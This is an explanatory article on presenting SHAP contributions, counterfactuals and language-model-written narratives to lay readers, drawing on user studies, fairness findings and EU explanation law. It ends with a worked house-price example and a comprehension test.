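*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar classification to choose explanations for a bank's customers. It uses the SHAP contributions for one case to answer "Why?" and counterfactuals to answer "Why not?" and "How to be that?".

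The occasion is often a good clue to what a reader wants to know. Someone who has just received an estimate probably wants to know why it is high or low, someone reading about extensions wants to know how an extension would change it, and a rejected borrower wants to know how to get the loan. If the occasion isn't a clue, the website can list the questions and let the reader pick one.

### When a counterfactual is the better answer

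A counterfactual describes a change to the case that would change the result. The loan applicant's income of 40 thousand contributes −30 to the lender's score, at 2 points per thousand, because approved applicants earn 15 thousand more on average. If the applicant's score is 12 points below the passing mark, a counterfactual would be that the model would have approved them with an income of 46 thousand, which is 6 thousand more. From the −30 alone, they might conclude that they need to earn another 15 thousand. That is the distance to the average approved applicant's income, which is more than they need to reach the passing mark.

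A prediction usually has several counterfactuals, since the same applicant might also have passed with a smaller debt. DiCE, one of the programs that State and colleagues used, therefore produces a varied set. Developers have to exclude impossible changes, such as becoming ten years younger. A counterfactual also describes the current model, so a lender that presents it as advice should add that it does not guarantee approval next year, when the applicant's other details and the model may be different.

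According to a news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people standing in for patients were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than physicians were. This finding concerns satisfaction, not understanding. Participants in the 2023 study by Xuan and colleagues often misjudged what a counterfactual showed, so lenders that use counterfactuals should test them on readers too.

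### Putting the baseline into words

The homeowner can't tell from the label "base value: 200" that the number is an average, or what it is an average of. A full sentence can make both clear: "Our model's average estimate for houses sold in your town last year was 200,000."

ChatGPT occasionally confused the waterfall plot's symbols for the baseline and the prediction when the *ContextualSHAP* package sent it SHAP charts and values to explain in writing. The package now includes definitions of both symbols with every request. Lay readers who see the symbols without definitions are probably at least as likely to confuse them.

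The comparison is easiest to describe when the baseline is a single case. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) explained cancer risks by comparing each patient with an imaginary healthy person of the same sex, a 40-year-old non-smoker with a body mass index of 25, so they could describe the effect of being 65 rather than 40. The homeowner's baseline is instead an average over many houses, some with gardens and some without, so it would be false to say "your garden added 20,000 compared with having no garden".

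Readers also need to know whether a higher number is good or bad for them. Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, investigated whether it helps to present every contribution in terms of the outcome that the user sees as positive. Suppose a lender's average predicted risk of default is 10%, and late payments add 12 percentage points for one borrower, making 22%. The lender could instead start from an average repayment chance of 90% and say that late payments lowered it by 12 points, to 78%. Only the signs of the contributions change, so the rewording loses no information. However, the positive outcome depends on the reader, since a higher predicted house price is good for the homeowner but bad for a buyer.

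### Stories written by a language model

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) report the most direct test of text against SHAP plots. They gave GPT-4 a description of the data, the model's prediction, and a table of each feature's value and contribution. They then asked it for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that covered only the most important features and ended with a summary. They call these stories SHAPstories.

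Their best-known result comes from a survey of 66 lay readers, who found the stories to be convincing interpretations of the prediction in 93% of cases. A false story can be convincing, so this figure doesn't show that anyone understood the model. In a separate survey, 36 data scientists who also saw the force plot found the stories convincing in 78% of cases. Most thought the stories would help a general audience, but only 39% agreed that the stories made them more confident in their own understanding.

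Martens and colleagues tested comprehension in another survey, in which 68 lay people played the part of a bank employee assessing loan applicants. Each answered four questions with a story and the same four with a SHAP plot, about a different applicant each time:

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 84% | 34% |
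| How would a change in two features be likely to affect the decision? | 65% | 49% |
| Which statement matches the story or plot? | 68% | 62% |
| Would you grant the loan? (Same decision as the model) | 44% | 44% |

The first two differences are statistically significant, and the first is very large. But GPT-4 had to end every story with a summary, so readers could answer the first question by finding the option that resembled it. People with the plot had to work out a summary themselves. Providing a summary is an advantage if the aim is to give readers the gist, but the result doesn't show that they could explain the model's assessment in any other way. The applicants also differed between the two formats, so some of the gap may come from an easier case or easier answer options.

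The second question asks for a what-if inference, which contributions don't support in general. The researchers determined the right answer from the model's actual behaviour. Story readers may have done better because the story encouraged a common-sense guess that happened to be right for this model. The third question comes closest to a plain test of reading, but its six-point difference could be due to chance. The fourth measures whether readers agree with the model, and they can understand a decision without agreeing with it.

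Preferences are a poor substitute for measurements. In the same survey, 72% of the 68 people preferred the stories for speed, yet on average they took 11% longer to answer with a story than with a plot.

### Text and charts for cancer risks

Rago and colleagues ran two studies, one with 94 members of the public and one with 69 medical students. They used QCancer, a tool for estimating cancer risk, to make predictions for fictitious patients. They explained these predictions with SHAP and with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which sets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how much the prediction changes.

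Occlusion-1 shows how a prediction would change if one input were different, so its results are easy to put into words. But they don't add up to the prediction. One patient, Joyce, had a predicted risk of 31.9%. Without her difficulty swallowing, the risk would have been about 1%, so Occlusion-1 gave this symptom 30.8 percentage points. It gave her age 28.7 and her indigestion 22.1, and the six amounts shown came to 108 points. Each amount correctly describes the effect of a single change, but a reader who took them for shares of the 31.9% would be badly confused.

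Everyone saw SHAP charts. Half also saw Occlusion-1 charts, and the other half saw Occlusion-1 as text. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10:

| Average rating | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Members of the public found the simpler method, Occlusion-1, no clearer than SHAP when both appeared as charts, which suggests that the text format made Occlusion-1 clearer to them. The students rated the text and chart versions of Occlusion-1 about equally. Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP as text because they could not think of a manageable wording that would represent it fairly, so the studies don't show whether text would make SHAP clearer.

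The ratings measure how well people felt they understood. To test whether they did, the researchers asked them to choose which of four descriptions explained the percentages in the explanation. Between about 24% and 39% chose correctly, depending on the method and the group, while guessing would give 25%. SHAP and Occlusion-1 did not differ significantly. The analysis combined Occlusion-1 charts and text, so it can't show whether text improved understanding.

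Yet most participants could find the most important feature. Each person saw four explanations, and 72% of the public and 86% of the students identified the feature correctly in at least three. People can evidently pick out the largest number in an explanation without knowing what the number means, so a test that asks only for the most important feature will make an explanation look better understood than it is.

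### Text beside a chart

In a study with five lay people and two doctors, *ContextualSHAP* compared SHAP charts alone, charts with a generic text from ChatGPT, and charts with a text tailored to the setting and the reader. The lay people's average rating out of 5 rose from 1.55 to 2.64 and then to 3.28. The doctors' rose from 3.25 with the charts alone to 4.2 with the tailored text. Participants also valued getting the text in their own language. Each explanation took about 15 seconds to generate and cost less than two cents.

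All of these are ratings. The lay people's confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 to 3.8, but the study had no comprehension questions to check whether they had understood it.

A few sentences with a bar chart are a reasonable choice for the homeowner, since readers new to both bar charts and force plots made fewer mistakes with bar charts. The text can state the baseline and the warning, which a bar chart leaves out, and the chart lets her compare the sizes of the contributions. This recommendation combines results from separate studies, and none of the three studies of text tested whether people understand text and a chart together better than either alone.

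### When the text is wrong

Generated text can contradict the data it describes. Martens and colleagues print a story by GPT-4 about a rejected loan applicant who lives in "their own house", although the table above it lists the applicant's housing as rented. They used the first response they got and had not searched for a bad example.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) measured such errors systematically and found that every language model reported at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset. But a story usually mentions several values. If each has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, a story with six values has a 47% chance of containing at least one mistake.

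The most frequent errors were statements that sounded reasonable but contradicted the SHAP values. Sometimes the language model followed common assumptions about the subject instead of those values. For example, GPT-4o mini sometimes named the state of the applicant's current account as the main reason for a credit decision even when SHAP ranked another feature first. SHAP ranked the account first for 57% of men but only 38% of women, so the stories named the right main reason for 90% of men and 65% of women. A lender that used these stories would unintentionally give women worse explanations.

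In other cases nothing in the data seemed to support a rejection, and the language model made up a reason. The sample text in *ContextualSHAP* contains a milder invention, that a patient's high level of one liver enzyme may be due to alcohol use. The prediction came from laboratory results and demographic data, with no record of drinking. The developers had included safety instructions with the request. A patient could easily conclude that the model had detected a drinking problem.

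Developers can automate part of the checking. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a method in which a language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the finished text. The system then compares them with the SHAP table and sends back corrections. This would catch the error about the rented house but would probably miss the invented claim about alcohol, because the table has no entry for alcohol to compare it with. A further check should flag anything in the text that is not a feature of the model.

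The website doesn't need a language model to explain only three features. A person can write the sentences once, and a program can fill in the names, directions and amounts. The result is less lively than a story, but the program can't introduce a new cause.

### When the text is persuasive

A correct explanation can still make readers too confident in a wrong prediction. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered* (2026) found that explanations from language models made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. Only a format that gave arguments both for and against the answer helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. A list of contributions doesn't provide both kinds of argument, even when some contributions are positive and others negative. Road noise, for example, lowers the homeowner's estimate but isn't a reason to doubt it.

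Making the text more persuasive doesn't seem to help. Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o write explanations in neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive styles. The style made no significant difference to the accuracy of people's decisions. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive texts may have slowed readers down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. These explanations did not use SHAP, but the result is a good reason not to ask a language model to make its explanations persuasive.

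In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to explain forecasts of a household's electricity consumption. The readers were language models, which had to judge, for example, how large the forecast's error was. They were right 42% of the time when given the SHAP values and the forecasting model's accuracy figures, and 39% of the time when also given a written explanation. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and seemed to make the readers worse at noticing unusual cases in which the forecast was unreliable. People may react differently, so these results are best treated as effects to test for in human readers.

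Fluent text isn't always harmful, though. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested university students on two kinds of problem. In one study, 27 students solved visual puzzles more accurately when they saw an AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In the other, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that answered six of ten questions correctly. Explanations written by a language model led to the highest accuracy and the most corrections of the AI's mistakes, ahead of explanations by human experts.

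Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written problem, but they caution that the studies differed in too many ways to isolate a cause. Another possible reason is that students could check each step of an argument against the question. If checking is what helped, a written explanation of a loan decision should appear beside the values and contributions it describes, so that readers can at least notice when it calls a renter a "house owner".

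### Contesting a decision

A rejected borrower may want an explanation to challenge the decision. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to have a human intervene. State and colleagues asked experts on this law to take the role of a bank's legal consultant and judge explanations for the bank's rejected customers. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and eight of them saw SHAP charts for individual customers. The researchers also held six follow-up interviews.

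The experts split evenly on whether the SHAP charts would let a customer contest a decision effectively. One comment was that customers would "know where to further inquire", and another was that people can contest a decision without understanding the explanation. Experts called the charts confusing in several answers, and one thought plain text would probably be easier for an average customer. A small majority also judged that the charts gave too little information about the reasons for the decision.

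The experts agreed more strongly that the charts were inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. Counterfactuals did slightly better for contesting a decision, with a small majority in favour, but no better for checking lawfulness. One expert thought a counterfactual would be great for making a customer happy, but saw no way to use it to assess the risk of discrimination.

The study included too few experts, and no customers, to show how useful the charts are in a real dispute. The split is still understandable, because customers can contest a decision on different grounds. If the bank has recorded two late payments that belong to someone else, a chart labelled "late payments = 2" reveals the error. A force plot may leave small contributions unlabelled, so the bank should also list all the data it used. A customer who suspects that the model treats women worse than men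 can't confirm it from her own chart, because she would need to know how the model treats other people.

EU law now requires more than a chart of contributions in some cases. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that under the GDPR, a company that makes an automated decision about a person must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. The case concerned a person in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, but it may be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right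 to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to significant decisions that use certain high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, but would not normally cover a house-price estimate on a website. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for such high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, so lenders need to check which timetable is in force.

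### The house example in three sentences

Suppose the background data are the houses sold in the homeowner's town last year. The website could put this beside a bar chart:

> Our model estimates that your house would sell for 250,000, which is 50,000 more than its average estimate for houses sold in your town last year (200,000). Of that difference, floor area accounts for +45,000, the garden for +20,000 and road noise for −15,000. You can't work out from these figures how the estimate or the sale price would change if you altered the house, or whether 250,000 is the right price.

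The first sentence states the baseline and the difference to be explained. The second uses "accounts for" because "your garden is worth 20,000" would present a share of the prediction as a market value. It doesn't explain why buyers might dislike noise, because the model has no information about their reasons.

The third sentence addresses the two wrong conclusions the homeowner is most likely to draw. She may skip or forget it, so the website should also include links that help her check those conclusions. One link could let her change a feature and rerun the model, and another could show how far the model's estimates have been from actual sale prices.

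### A five-question test

The website can test this explanation with the questions below. Every question has a fourth option, "You can't tell from this explanation", because if only the last question had it, readers could guess that it was the answer.

| Question | Other options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the figure of 200,000? | The lowest offer to accept; the model's average estimate for houses sold in the town last year; the price of this house without a garden | The model's average estimate for houses sold in the town last year |
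| 2. Which feature had the smallest effect on the estimate? | Floor area; garden; road noise | Road noise |
| 3. How did road noise affect the estimate? | It raised it; it lowered it; it had no effect | It lowered it |
| 4. How far above the average do the three features together put the estimate? | 80,000; 65,000; 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5. What would happen to the estimate if the owner paved over the garden? | It would fall by 20,000; it would stay the same; it would rise | You can't tell from this explanation |

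The wrong options help diagnose mistakes. In question 4, someone who answers 80,000 has added the contribution of road noise instead of subtracting it, and someone who answers 65,000 has left it out. The question asks about all three features because only the full set of contributions is certain to add up to the difference between the baseline and the prediction.

The testers should be people like the website's users, and they should get no tutorial that users won't get. Each tester should see one randomly chosen version, such as the text, the bar chart or both. The test needs about 80 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80% correct on one question, and about 290 per version for a difference between 70% and 80%.

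Each question should have its own score, because a good average could hide a failure on the fifth. If many people miss the first question, the description of the baseline needs rewriting. If people get the first four right but still answer that the estimate would fall by 20,000, better wording may not be enough. In that case, the website should show the model's estimate without the garden next to the +20,000.
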